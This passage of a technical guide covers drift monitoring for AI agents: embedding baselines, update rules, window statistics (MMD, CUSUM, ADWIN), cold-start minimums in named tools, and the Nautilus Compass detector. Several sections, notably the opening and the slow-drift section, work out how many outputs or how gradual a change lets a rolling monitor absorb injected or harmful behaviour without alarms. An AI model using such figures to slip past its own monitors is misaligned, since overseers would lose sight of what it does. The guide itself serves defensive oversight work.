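The first 62 new outputs all raise an alarm, and the 63rd passes. Once the guard has accepted 78 outputs, it flags the old job instead, so an agent that returns to its former work will set off alarms again. The guard accepts a smaller change sooner. If the new outputs start at a distance of 0.5 from the old ones, 22 are enough.

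The number of days this takes depends on the traffic. A busy server may return 62 replies in an hour, while one that the agent calls twice a day would need a month. The weight limits how far each accepted output can move the centroid, but nothing limits how many outputs arrive in a day. One of the guard's tests records 50 outputs at a right angle to the old ones and checks that the old direction still dominates. In a comment there, the author explains that the guard protects the baseline by limiting how fast it changes, and that 1,000 such outputs would move it completely.

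These figures also assume that the new job replaces the old one. If the agent keeps both, the new job's weight in the centroid can never rise much above its share of the outputs. Outputs from the new job only pass once that weight reaches 46%, which takes about 250 outputs in total if the work is split evenly. If the new job makes up a fifth of the work, its distance settles at about 0.76, and the guard flags it for as long as the agent does that job, even if someone accepts every output. No choice of α fixes this, so the operator needs a separate baseline for the new job, or nearest-neighbour scoring.

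### The update dilemma

In these calculations, someone or something accepted the flagged outputs. An operator has to choose a rule for this, and both simple rules fail.

One rule keeps flagged outputs out of the baseline. If the agent takes on a legitimate new job and all its new outputs are flagged, the centroid never moves towards them. The thousandth new output scores 1.000, just as the first did. The operator gets an alarm for every one of these normal outputs and will probably start to ignore alarms, including those for real problems.

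The other rule adds every output to the baseline, so both legitimate and harmful changes stop raising alarms after a while. If an injected command or a faulty update changes the agent's outputs, the baseline adapts as quickly as it would to a legitimate change, and 62 outputs later the guard labels the new behaviour normal.

According to Zeph's configuration notes, a lower weight resists slow manipulation better but adapts more slowly to legitimate changes. At a weight of 0.001, a change at a right angle would take about 620 accepted outputs to become normal, whether it was good or bad. The distance is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires other information.

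A human reviewer is the most direct source. The monitor queues flagged outputs and adds them to the baseline only if the reviewer approves them. This requires the monitor to store the text of each flagged output, because the guard's results don't include it. Outputs from one new job should have similar embeddings, so the monitor can group them and show the reviewer only a few from each group. A harmful output may then go unnoticed among similar harmless ones.

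Approval should also take effect faster than the guard's update allows. With an update weight of 0.01, a reviewer who approves the new job after reading five examples would still see dozens more alarms about it. A better design would start a second baseline from the approved outputs and accept any output close to either baseline. Under Zeph's default, ten approved outputs would be enough to start scoring against the second baseline.

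This review covers only flagged outputs. Outputs below the threshold still enter the baseline unread, and a series of small changes can move the centroid a long way. Reading a small random sample of unflagged outputs as well would give some protection.

Records of deliberate changes can help the reviewer. Zeph stores a fingerprint of each tool's name, description and input format, and logs a warning if the description or format has changed since the last session. If a server's distances jump just after such a warning, a tool update is the likely cause, though the update may be malicious. For an agent's own outputs, the equivalent is a log of changes to its instructions, model version and tools. An operator who has just rewritten the instructions can expect a jump and collect a new baseline. A jump with no matching log entry deserves investigation before any of the new outputs are added to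 the baseline.

Mnemo, also a Rust library, leaves baseline updates to a person instead of the monitor. It scores each agent's embeddings by z-score, and only if a trained baseline for that agent already exists. The person has to choose when to update the baseline and which outputs to train on, but can inspect those outputs first and compare the new baseline with the old one.

Saving a dated copy of the centroid every week or so is useful whichever rule an operator picks. Each copy is only 384 numbers, so a year of them takes up well under a megabyte. An exponential average can't return to an earlier state by itself, because it doesn't keep the outputs that went into it. If an operator finds out in June that the agent has misbehaved since April, a saved copy lets them restore the baseline from March.

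## The Agent Stability Index: how long the reference window should be

The Agent Stability Index compares an agent system's last 50 interactions with a fixed baseline, whereas Zeph's guard compares each new text with a moving one. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposed the index for teams of language-model agents that work together over hundreds of steps. The index is a weighted average of 12 measures, each scaled so that 1 means perfect stability.

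| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | similarity of outputs, similarity of reasoning, match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use | 0.25 | choice of tools, order of calls, values passed to tools |
| Coordination | 0.25 | agreement between agents, messages per hand-off, adherence to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | output length, new kinds of error, human interventions |

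Only the first measure resembles the distance scores described so far. It is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the agent's outputs for equivalent inputs at different times. Matching the inputs prevents a change of subject from looking like drift, but it only works if similar requests recur. The measure makes up a third of its group, so its weight in the index is 0.10. If it fell from 1 to 0 while the other 11 measures stayed at 1, the index would only drop to 0.90.

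The first 20 interactions of each workflow form the baseline. After that, Rath computes the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and raises an alarm when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows.

All of Rath's results come from a simulation of 847 workflows in office automation, financial analysis and compliance, using assumed behaviour for GPT-4 and two Claude models. The index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions. This is a smaller drop than the one needed to trigger an alarm, and Rath doesn't say how long an alarm typically takes. Drifted systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions and don't show how quickly real agents drift. However, the paper's list of limitations refers to data from financial services as if they had been collected there.

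A quarter of the simulated workflows reached the 0.85 mark by interaction 52. A 50-interaction window ending there includes 18 of the 20 baseline interactions, so more than a third of its data comes from the baseline.

### What three windows in a row add

Rath doesn't state how far the window moves between calculations. If it moves by one interaction, three consecutive windows cover only 52 interactions and share 48 of them. The second and third low values then add little evidence to the first.

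Suppose a healthy agent's index has a 5% chance of being below the threshold in any given window. The chance that three windows in a row are all below it is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, if the windows don't overlap. If each window starts one interaction after the previous one, the chance rises to about 3.6%, assuming the index behaves like an average of independent, normally distributed values. With that much overlap, the rule prevents few false alarms.

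It also doesn't filter out a single very odd interaction, which stays in the window for 50 steps. To prevent one interaction from appearing in three consecutive windows, the window has to move by at least 25 interactions at a time. Windows that don't overlap give the strongest protection, but the baseline and three full windows then take 170 interactions. The median simulated workflow had 127, so at least half of the workflows would have ended before the first possible alarm.

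### Accuracy against delay

A longer reference window gives a more accurate average. If the outputs are independent, the error shrinks with the square root of their number N, so halving it takes four times as many outputs. For embeddings of length 1, the typical distance between the centroid of N outputs and the agent's long-run centroid is

√( (1 − r²) / N )

Here r is the length of the long-run centroid, which equals the average cosine similarity between the outputs and the centroid. If the outputs' average cosine distance from the centroid is 0.2, r is 0.8.

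| Window length N | Typical error of the centroid | Outputs after an abrupt change until half the window is new |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.13 | 10 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 25 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 500 |

The delay is proportional to N. An exponential average like Zeph's involves the same choice, with the update weight in place of N.

However, an agent's outputs are rarely independent. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* points out that users adapt to earlier answers and that tools create feedback loops. If the correlation between outputs is 0.5 for neighbours and halves with each further step, an average of 50 outputs is only about as accurate as an average of 17 independent ones. Rath's 20 baseline interactions would be equivalent to about seven independent ones. An operator can reduce this problem by taking the baseline from many separate tasks instead of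 the opening steps of one.

The best length also depends on how fast the agent changes, which the operator doesn't know beforehand. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a review of methods for data streams, notes that large windows may miss rapid changes and small windows may miss gradual ones. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, argue that the choice of windows partly determines whether a monitor finds any change. In their example, the average of a noisy value climbs from 0 to 10. If the monitor splits this stretch in the middle, the two halves average about 2.5 and 7.5, which shows only half the real change. With a later split, the newer part would describe the latest state better, but the older part would cover almost the whole climb.

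Gower-Winter and colleagues mention earlier work that keeps several reference windows of different lengths at once. This should add little overhead for a monitor that already stores its embeddings, but each additional window is another source of false alarms.

### Comparing two windows

Scoring one output at a time catches a large change fastest, because the first affected output can raise the alarm. It works poorly for a small, lasting change. If a change raises an agent's distances by half a standard deviation, the z-scores average 0.5, and only about one in 160 exceeds a threshold of 3. The average of 50 z-scores has a standard deviation of 0.14, so a rise of 0.5 is easy to see.

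That calculation treats the baseline as exact. If the monitor compares the average of W recent distances with the average of M baseline distances, the standard deviation of the difference is

s √( 1/W + 1/M )

where s is the standard deviation of a single distance. With a recent window of 50 and a baseline of 20, the half-deviation change is only 1.9 times this error. A longer recent window hardly helps: even with unlimited recent data, the ratio would be 2.2. With 200 baseline outputs and the recent window still at 50, it is 3.2. An operator who copied Rath's design would therefore gain more from a longer baseline than from a longer window.

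Average distances can also stay the same while the outputs change. A two-sample test avoids this by comparing the outputs themselves. One widely used test is based on the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It needs a kernel k(a, b), a function that gives a high value for similar outputs and a low one for dissimilar outputs. Let x and x′ be outputs from the reference window, and y and y′ outputs from the recent one:

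MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

If the agent hasn't changed, pairs from different windows should be as similar as pairs from the same window, so the result should be close to 0. The formula in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (2021) lacks the factor of 2, but without it the terms don't cancel when the windows match.

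This test can detect the change that single-output scores missed in the two-job agent, which went from an even split between refunds and queries to 95% refunds. If the kernel is the dot product and the vectors for the two jobs are at a right angle, the average similarity is 0.5 between reference outputs, 0.905 between recent outputs, and 0.5 across the two windows. MMD² is therefore 0.5 + 0.905 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.405.

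With this kernel, MMD is the straight-line distance between the two centroids. If an agent replaced its two jobs with two new ones whose outputs had the same centroid, MMD would be 0. A Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2), detects this change. If the new jobs are at a right angle to each other and at 60 degrees to both old ones, MMD² is 0.155. *AgentProv* (2026) states that, in general, MMD with a "characteristic" kernel is 0 only when the two distributions are identical. Its own kernel compares tool choices and equals 1 when an agent picks the same tool in the same test situation, and 0 otherwise.

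Kernels able to detect any difference may perform poorly on small samples, according to *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which used MMD to check whether a provider serves the model it advertises. In that paper, a simpler kernel that compares texts position by position worked well and tended to detect fine-tuning and quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory).

To set a threshold, an operator can pool the outputs from the two windows, shuffle them into two new groups many times, and count how often the new groups give a value as large as the original windows did. Shuffling assumes that the order of the outputs carries no information, but an agent's outputs depend on one another, so shuffling whole tasks is safer than shuffling single outputs. The operator can also set the threshold by comparing pairs of past windows from periods without known problems.

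Window tests are useful when each text looks ordinary on its own. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes attackers who send a model many plausible questions to copy it, where only the traffic as a whole differs from that of normal users.

The monitor needs little computing power. With 200 reference outputs and 50 recent ones, it compares about 31,000 pairs. For much longer histories, *Maximum Mean Discrepancy on Exponential Windows for Online Change Detection* (Kalinke, Heyden and colleagues, 2022) presents a version whose memory use grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations.

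### Adding up small deviations

A CUSUM, the running sum of z-scores each reduced by an allowance κ, doesn't need a fixed recent window. It raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a level h. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university slides by Bourazas (2026), recommends setting κ to half the shift the operator wants to detect, measured in standard deviations. With this setting, no other chart with the same average time between false alarms detects that shift faster on average.

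JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length)*, a guide from a statistics software maker, compares a CUSUM chart with a chart that judges each observation separately. The CUSUM chart takes an average of 10 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while the other chart takes 44. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the averages are 38 and 155.

A CUSUM also accumulates any error in the baseline. With κ = 0.5, h = 5, normally distributed scores and an exact baseline, false alarms come about 940 outputs apart, by a standard approximation. A mean estimated from 20 independent outputs is typically off by 0.22 standard deviations. If the estimate is too low by that much, the interval shrinks to about 170 outputs. With 200 baseline outputs, the typical error is 0.07, and an estimate too low by that amount gives an interval of about 530.

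The sum described so far detects only rising distances. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online textbook, adds a second sum for falling values. An agent monitor could use the second sum to detect when the agent starts giving nearly the same reply to everything, which can bring its outputs unusually close to the centroid.

### Adaptive windows

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN, which adjusts the window length to the data. The window grows while the data look stable. The algorithm repeatedly cuts it into an older and a newer part, and if their averages differ by more than a statistical bound, it reports a change and drops old data. For parts with n₀ and n₁ values, the basic bound is

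ε = √( ln(4n / δ) / (2m) ), with n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

A smaller δ means fewer false alarms.

This bound allows for values spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, but one agent's cosine distances may occupy only a small part of it. If the average distance doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, ADWIN needs almost 7,000 outputs after the change to raise an alarm, assuming δ = 0.002 and equally many outputs before the change. Bifet and Gavaldà also give a bound that uses the observed variance. If the distances have a standard deviation of 0.028, as in the first worked example, ADWIN needs a little over 300 outputs with this bound.

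Tests in other fields found similar problems. In *AdaptLSTM* (2026), a study of cloud-computing load forecasts, ADWIN monitored forecast errors that averaged about 0.17. ADWIN reported no change in any of the four drift scenarios, even with a permissive δ of 0.05.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) used ADWIN to decide when to retrain a classifier. ADWIN never triggered in 27 configurations with gradual drift. On credit-card fraud data, where fraud is rare and the errors fluctuate strongly, it used up the whole retraining budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 calibration runs. ADWIN therefore still needs tuning. Dasari calibrated δ separately for each dataset and skipped the first 300 samples while the classifier was still settling.

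Updating the baseline on a fixed schedule is a serious alternative to updating it when a detector reports a change. Gower-Winter and colleagues compared resetting classifiers at regular intervals with resetting them whenever ADWIN reported a change. Regular resets gave higher accuracy on 8 of 11 data streams with a naive Bayes classifier and on 5 of 11 with a decision tree. These tests measured accuracy against known answers, which an agent's operator seldom has, but an operator can update a baseline on a schedule just as easily.

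Another drawback of using ADWIN to monitor agents is that when it detects a change, it discards the old data and continues with the new, whether the change was good or bad. An operator who uses it should save the discarded outputs until someone has found the cause of the change.

### A drift too slow for a rolling baseline

Suppose the embedding of each output of an agent is turned 0.1 degrees from the one before, always in the same direction. The embeddings of the last 50 outputs then lie between 0.1 and 5 degrees behind the newest, and their centroid is 2.55 degrees behind it. The cosine distance between the newest embedding and the centroid is 1 − cos 2.55°, or about 0.001, for every new output.

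| Outputs since the start | Distance from the last 50 | Distance from the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| 300 | 0.001 | 0.134 |
| 600 | 0.001 | 0.500 |
| 900 | 0.001 | 1.000 |

After 900 outputs, the agent's output has turned 90 degrees from where it started and has no similarity to its first output. The rolling monitor has detected nothing unusual at any point.

A longer rolling window doesn't solve this. With 500 outputs, the distance rises to 0.094, but once the window has filled during the drift, each past output was just as far from its own window. With some ordinary variation added, the z-scores would stay around zero, and a CUSUM would not accumulate. Comparing the last 50 outputs with the 50 before them gives a distance of only 0.004, while comparing them with a window from 300 outputs earlier gives 0.134. Leaving a gap therefore makes slow drift easier to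 see, although after a lasting change the earlier window also eventually fills with outputs from after the change.

Simulations show the same effect. *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) simulates an agent that gradually moves from safe tools to riskier ones. A score with a rolling reference peaked at 0.388 and then fell to 0.270, although the agent hadn't returned to its earlier behaviour, while a score with a frozen reference kept rising. The comparison comes from a single run, and the two scores measure partly different things, so only their trends are comparable. In a simulation by Helm and colleagues, a harmful change spread over 800 steps stayed largely within the limits of a chart with a 200-step rolling window, because the limits moved with it.

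### Keeping a fixed baseline beside the rolling one

Slow drift is therefore a strong reason to keep a fixed baseline alongside the rolling one. Using both also helps distinguish slow drift from abrupt change. An abrupt, lasting change should trigger alerts against both baselines at first, and after a while only against the fixed one. A slow drift may trigger alerts only against the fixed baseline from the start.

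The fixed baseline creates extra work when the agent's job legitimately changes. If a company asks its refund agent to handle invoices too, the new outputs may keep triggering alarms until someone confirms that the change is intended and collects a new baseline.

A program that acts on the baseline without a person's approval can do more damage. One of Rath's proposed remedies adds examples from the baseline period to the agent's instructions, and adds more as the index falls. In the simulation, this reduced drift by 70%. But if the job has changed for good reason, the remedy would push the agent back towards its old work.

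*AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for the first baseline. It suggests updating the baseline with weekly rolling windows for agents under active development, and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. It warns that a monitor whose baseline is frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as abnormal. The advice covers measures such as tool choices, task completion and how often an agent hands over to a human. AWS gives no experiments to support the periods.

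Two weeks is long enough to include each day of the week twice, but the number of outputs varies between agents. An agent that produces ten outputs a day will have 140, and one that produces a thousand a day will have 14,000. An operator should therefore check both the number of days and the number of outputs.

The update interval also limits which slow changes can be detected. If the agent that turns 0.1 degrees per output writes 20 outputs a day, it turns 14 degrees in a week, a distance of 0.03, which may be within its normal variation. In 30 days it turns 60 degrees, a distance of 0.5. Monthly updates leave enough time for this drift to show, while weekly updates could absorb each week's change into the reference before the drift is large enough to detect.

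AWS also recommends viewing anomalies alongside software release records and sending changes in behaviour to a human reviewer. If the reviewer approves a new fixed baseline for the refund agent, AWS's guidance suggests collecting it would take another two to four weeks. Until then, the operator has only the rolling baseline for the new work, and slow drift in how the agent handles invoices could go unnoticed.

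## How much history monitoring tools require before they score

A new baseline takes time to collect, and tool makers disagree about how much history a monitor needs before it can score anything. Published requirements range from one response to several hundred runs, where a run is one complete task. Examples across this range include the Python packages *Drift//Monitor* (distributed as driftmonitor-ai), *DriftShield*, *Driftbase* and *agentnorm*, and the monitoring service in GOVERN Probe's *Drift Detection*.

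| Tool | History required | What it compares with that history |
|---|---|---|
| *Drift//Monitor* 0.1.0 | 1 response by default | embeddings of later responses |
| *DriftShield* 0.1.1 | 30 runs | tokens used, tool sequences, running time |
| *Driftbase* 0.8.0 | 30 runs per version | 12 measures, including outcomes, tool order and speed |
| GOVERN Probe | 100 responses | topic, tone, length, format, refusals |
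| *agentnorm* 0.2.0 | 300 runs in its example | tools called, their order, number of calls, amount and ownership of data |

Only Drift//Monitor relies mainly on embeddings. DriftShield uses them too, but it compares each output with a written description of the agent's goal, so its 30 runs don't affect the embedding score. In Driftbase, tracking the meaning of outputs is optional.

A single response is a poor reference because it may be unlike the agent's usual work. In Drift//Monitor's quick-start example, the first message to the model is "Hello", so the reference will probably be a greeting. If the embeddings of refund answers and insults are both at right angles to the greeting's, both have a distance of 1 from it and the monitor can't distinguish them. Even a typical response makes a noisy reference. If an agent's outputs have an average cosine distance of 0.2 from their centroid, two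 random outputs have an average distance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 from each other.

Even if an operator gives Drift//Monitor a more suitable reference text, the package still needs later responses to estimate the usual distance, because it sets its alarm levels at 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations above the mean. Its documentation gives no minimum number of responses for that estimate.

### What a minimum buys

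The simplest alarm rule flags an output that lies further from the reference than any of n past outputs. If the agent hasn't changed and the order of the outputs carries no information, each of the n + 1 outputs is equally likely to be the furthest. The false-alarm rate is then 1/(n + 1), which is 4.8% with 20 past outputs and 1% with 99. These rates hold only if the past outputs were not used to form the reference.

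*GridAnchor* (2026), a system that checks messages from AI agents in energy networks, uses a more general version of this rule. It gives each new score a p-value:

p = (1 + number of past scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

An operator who flags every output with a p-value of 5% or less gets an average false-alarm rate of at most 5%, whatever the shape of the distribution. With fewer than 19 past scores, the p-value can't get that low, so no output is ever flagged. GridAnchor calibrates six kinds of claim separately, so each needs its own history. Similarly, an agent with five separate baselines would need 99 past outputs for each to reach a false-alarm rate of 1%.

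The rate of 1/(n + 1) is an average over all the histories the agent could have produced. If a monitor sets its threshold at the largest of 99 past distances and keeps it there, there is a 14% chance that its true false-alarm rate is above 2%.

A z-score can work with less history because it assumes a shape for the distribution. But the standard deviation has to be estimated from that history, and for n normally distributed observations the estimate has a typical relative error of about 1/√(2(n − 1)).

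| Past outputs | False alarms if the rule is "further than all of them" | Typical error of the standard deviation | False alarms if the rule is "z above 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 24% | 0.9% |
| 30 | 3.2% | 13% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 7% | 0.2% |
| unlimited | 0% | 0% | 0.13% |

With ten past outputs, the z-score raises seven times as many false alarms as it would with an exact baseline, and with 30 it raises a little over twice as many. Thirty is therefore a defensible minimum for roughly normal data, but it is too few to show whether the distances have a long upper tail.

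In agentnorm, the operator chooses what share of normal runs the monitor may flag, and the package divides this share equally among its five detectors. If the total is 1%, each detector gets 0.2%, and the package recommends at least 500 runs, almost the same as the 499 given by the 1/(n + 1) rule. The example has only 300 runs, of which apparently only 75 are available for setting thresholds. When there are too few runs, the package warns the operator and uses the highest score so far as the threshold. If every detector did this with 75 runs, each would flag about 1.3% of normal runs, and together they could flag up to 6.6%.

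Ranking outputs from most to least unusual takes less history than setting a threshold. Naagarajan and Streif report that their calibration stayed stable when they cut the number of successful reference runs from 21 to 5, though they considered 3 too few. However, the 10% false-alarm rate in their main results requires at least nine runs unless they make assumptions about the distribution.

Their minimum also counts only successful runs, which can be slow to collect. One of their agents succeeded at about 5% of its airline tasks, so they estimated that 64 successful runs would take roughly a thousand attempts.

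### Thirty outputs from one session

These minimums assume independent outputs. Outputs from the same session usually share a customer and a subject, so they resemble one another more than outputs from different sessions do. If every pair among K outputs has a correlation of ρ, they are worth only

K / (1 + (K − 1) ρ)

independent outputs. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) uses this formula for repeated answers to one question. With ρ = 0.2, thirty outputs from one session are worth 4.4 independent ones. Even an endless session would be worth only five. Six sessions with five outputs each are worth about 17.

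A one-session baseline also undermines the 1/(n + 1) rule. The next session may be about something else, and its first output could then be further away than anything in the history. Counting whole runs, as DriftShield and agentnorm do, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because thirty runs for one customer on one afternoon are also alike.

Mandal, in *Runtime Intent Drift*, proposes that before scoring each kind of behaviour, such as the servers an agent contacts, the monitor wait for seven full days and at least 20 events spread over at least three different hours. Mandal calls seven days a starting value that is too short for learning weekly patterns, and the prototype doesn't implement the rule yet.

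A minimum count can also conflict with a time limit. GOVERN Probe's baseline covers the last seven days, so an agent that writes ten responses a day has only 70 in its baseline and may never reach the required 100. Driftbase starts a new version every Monday if the operator doesn't name one and the code has no version tag, so an agent with 20 runs a week would never collect 30 for any version.

### Borrowing from similar agents

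A new agent can start with the baseline of similar agents and rely more on its own history as that grows. Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data*, propose this for people who log in to a company's systems:

baseline = n/(n + κ) × own average + κ/(n + κ) × group average

Here n is the number of the user's events in the recent window, 14 days by default, and κ is the value of n at which both averages have equal weight. With κ = 20, the user's own history has a weight of 20% after 5 events, 50% after 20 and 90% after 180. A user with no events for two weeks goes back to the group's baseline.

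Ghantasala and colleagues give no value for κ, but by a standard result in statistics, the combined average is most accurate when κ = σ²/τ², where σ² is the variance of one agent's outputs and τ² is the variance between the agents' long-run averages. For embeddings of length 1 with an average cosine distance of 0.2 from their centroid, σ² is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If the agents' centroids typically lie a Euclidean distance of 0.2 from the group's centroid, τ² is 0.04 and κ is 9. If they typically lie only 0.1 away, κ is 36, so a new agent should rely on the group for longer when the agents are more alike.

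There is little evidence yet that this weighting improves detection. On real attacks in a public set of login data, Ghantasala and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.73, while two simple baselines reached 0.76. That test covered the whole detector, so it doesn't show whether the weighting helped.

The group also has to be similar in the right way, as the failed transfer of Dubey's monitor from Qwen to Llama showed. An early version of agentnorm did even worse on a live system, where its detector for unfamiliar tools flagged every harmless run of an agent it had no history for. Its detector for the number of calls flagged 54% of those runs, and its detector for data volume flagged none.

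For a new agent, the package now uses the usual data volume of other agents as a baseline. It also checks whether a run touched another customer's data, which requires no history. It doesn't score the number of calls, because one agent may need three calls per task and another forty.

For text distances, an operator could borrow only part of a new agent's baseline from other agents. Agents with different jobs write about different things, so their centroids probably won't transfer. The standard deviation of their distances might transfer if the jobs are equally varied. The new agent could then use a centroid from its own first outputs and a standard deviation from the other agents.

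*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a shared format for group baselines. It is an Internet-Draft, an internet standards proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has not endorsed it. A monitor that follows AEBA compares an agent with its own last 24 hours, its last 90 days and a peer group of agents with a common purpose or role. A recognised authority signs the group's member list, so an agent can't claim to belong to a group with looser standards. Operators can also exchange signed baselines, so an agent can keep its history when it moves to a new environment.

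AEBA's baselines cover measures such as events per minute, the variety of tools and the cost per task, but not embeddings. Sharif sets no minimum number of events and gives no rule for shifting weight from the group's baseline to the agent's own.

An agent created for one job never builds up a history, so a group baseline is the only option. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a security chief's example of AI activity that lasted just 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The article also covers a survey by the security company Abnormal AI, in which nearly half of security professionals said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents.

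### Starting from descriptions or test tasks

Written examples of normal behaviour can also replace missing history. Reiss, Kour and colleagues (2024), in *From Zero to Hero*, tested this on queries to banking chatbots, where the task was to flag questions outside the permitted topics. Their method, ColdFusion, uses ChatGPT to write an example query for each permitted topic and takes the embeddings of these examples as references. It then assigns each real query to the nearest reference and moves each reference to the median of its example and the queries assigned to it. A new query's score is its distance from the nearest reference.

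Nobody labelled the real queries, and 5% of them were off topic. Reiss and colleagues compared ColdFusion with a detector that used only the examples and one that used only the distance to the nearest past query. These are their results with one of two embedding models:

| Average AUROC | Banking77 | CLINC banking | CLINC credit cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.789 | 0.831 | 0.818 |
| History only, first tenth of the queries | 0.767 | 0.648 | 0.700 |
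| ColdFusion, first tenth | 0.817 | 0.823 | 0.848 |
| History only, all queries | 0.753 | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| ColdFusion, all queries | 0.823 | 0.892 | 0.890 |

For the two CLINC datasets, the first tenth is about 50 queries. At that stage, example queries alone worked much better than history alone, and on CLINC banking they slightly beat ColdFusion. Replacing the example queries with bare topic names sharply lowered the AUROC on CLINC banking, to 0.607.

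An agent's operator could similarly write a few sample outputs for each of the agent's jobs to use as references. To set an alarm threshold, the operator would still need real outputs to measure how far normal ones lie from the samples.

Test tasks can provide the baseline outputs before the agent has any users. TapPass' *Behavior drift monitor* describes a design that uses an agent's pre-deployment evaluation as the baseline for its later tool calls.

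However, real users' requests may differ from the test tasks. AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* recommends collecting the baseline from early production data, because actual performance may differ from the release criteria. A reasonable compromise is to start with test outputs and reset the threshold once there are enough production outputs.

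### When to restart the count

An old baseline can be misleading after an update. agentnorm keeps a separate history for each version of an agent, and a new prompt, model or set of permitted tools counts as a new version. GOVERN Probe lets the operator reset the baseline by hand after an intended change.

Restarting after every change can leave an agent without a working monitor much of the time. According to agentnorm's documentation, agent versions change weekly. At ten runs a day, a 30-run minimum would leave such an agent unscored for three days of every week, and a 100-run minimum would leave it unscored all week.

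The operator can reduce this gap by restarting the baseline only for the outputs the change affects. A new model can alter every output, so it justifies a full restart. A new tool mainly affects the outputs that involve it, so the operator can start a separate baseline for those and keep the old one for the rest. After a small prompt edit, the operator could use the weighting formula above, with the agent's previous version in place of the group, so that the old baseline gradually loses weight as new outputs come in.

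The operator should score the new version against the old baseline before retiring it, because restarting the baseline makes whatever the new version does count as normal, including any fault that came with the update. Driftbase supports this check by comparing two versions and returning one of four verdicts, from "SHIP" to "BLOCK". AEBA requires a signed record of every deployment change and counts an abrupt shift without one as a warning sign.

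A provider can also replace the model without telling the operator, so there may be no record to trigger a restart. For this case, agentnorm includes a canary test that uses MMD to compare the style of old and new answers.

This test has a minimum sample size too. With five prompts and one answer to each, its p-value can't fall below 1/16, so it can't detect a change at the 5% level. With ten prompts, it distinguished Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Amazon's Nova Pro in 99% of trials, but Claude Haiku 4.5 from Nova Lite in only 47%. With 20 prompts, it distinguished the second pair in 96% of trials.

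More history can delay an alarm. One of agentnorm's tools monitors the share of flagged runs for a rise and treats a long clean record as evidence that nothing has changed. In simulations where the share doubled from 1% to 2%, the median delay was 879 runs if the change came after 100 runs, and 2,724 if it came after 5,000. Restarting the tool's count with each new version should therefore help it detect a faulty update sooner.

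### Reporting a cold start

A monitor without enough history raises few or no alarms, which people can mistake for a sign of normal behaviour. In agentnorm's example, the result for a new version is "no anomaly", followed by a note that the version has no history and that three of the five detectors are uncalibrated. But the package's introductory code prints the explanation containing this note only for flagged runs, so an operator who copies that code won't see the note when the result is "no anomaly".

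The missing detectors can greatly reduce the number of abnormal runs agentnorm catches. In simulations with enough history, it caught every run in which the agent repeated a call ten times in a row, and 99% of runs with three extra calls. For a version with no history, it caught none of 1,000 runs with repeated or extra calls.

The monitor should therefore report such runs as "not scored". GOVERN Probe returns an empty value instead of a drift score until its baseline is ready. Mandal proposes a separate status for each kind of behaviour, such as "ready" or "learning", so that missing data never counts as normal.

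The distinction also affects the reported alarm rate. Suppose an agent completes 700 runs in the week after an update, and the monitor scores only the last 400 and flags four of them. The alarm rate is 1%, but a dashboard that counts the 300 unscored runs as normal will show 0.6%. The error is largest just after an update, when new faults are most likely.

Some checks work during a cold start. Zeph's guard searches for known attack patterns, and Driftbase can enforce the operator's own limits on errors and response times after five runs. According to its documentation, DriftShield has fixed limits that catch obvious problems such as 50 identical tool calls, but it sends no alerts during the first 30 runs, so an operator should test whether those limits work from the start. A person can also read the first 30 outputs to look for early faults and keep bad outputs out of the baseline.

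## Nautilus Compass: how the reference texts and the embedding model change the result

A monitor can score an agent's first message if a person has written the reference texts in advance. Nautilus Compass, an add-on for coding agents that the developer Chunxiao Wang released in 2026, compares embeddings of the user's prompts, not the agent's outputs, with written examples of good and bad conduct. It can warn that a request resembles past failures, but it doesn't measure whether the agent has moved away from its own past behaviour. Its tests are still useful because Wang changed the reference texts and the embedding model step by step, and anyone who embeds an agent's outputs has to make similar choices.

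The project's web page, Nautilus Platform's *nautilus-compass*, gives the number of examples as 25 positive and 35 negative. Leaving out the weights, the score of a prompt x is in essence

score(x) = P₃(x) − N₃(x)

Here P₃ is the average cosine similarity between x and the three closest positive examples, and N₃ is the same average for the three closest negative examples. If the score falls below a threshold, the add-on passes the score and the closest negative example to the agent with the prompt.

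### Five versions of one detector

Wang wrote 100 test prompts. Fifty matched good practice, such as verifying a result or looking for the root cause of a bug, and fifty matched bad practice, such as skipping checks or putting passwords in code. Each version in this table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Version | AUROC | Accuracy at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| General maxims, compared by centroid, with a Chinese-focused embedding model | 0.5056 | 55% |
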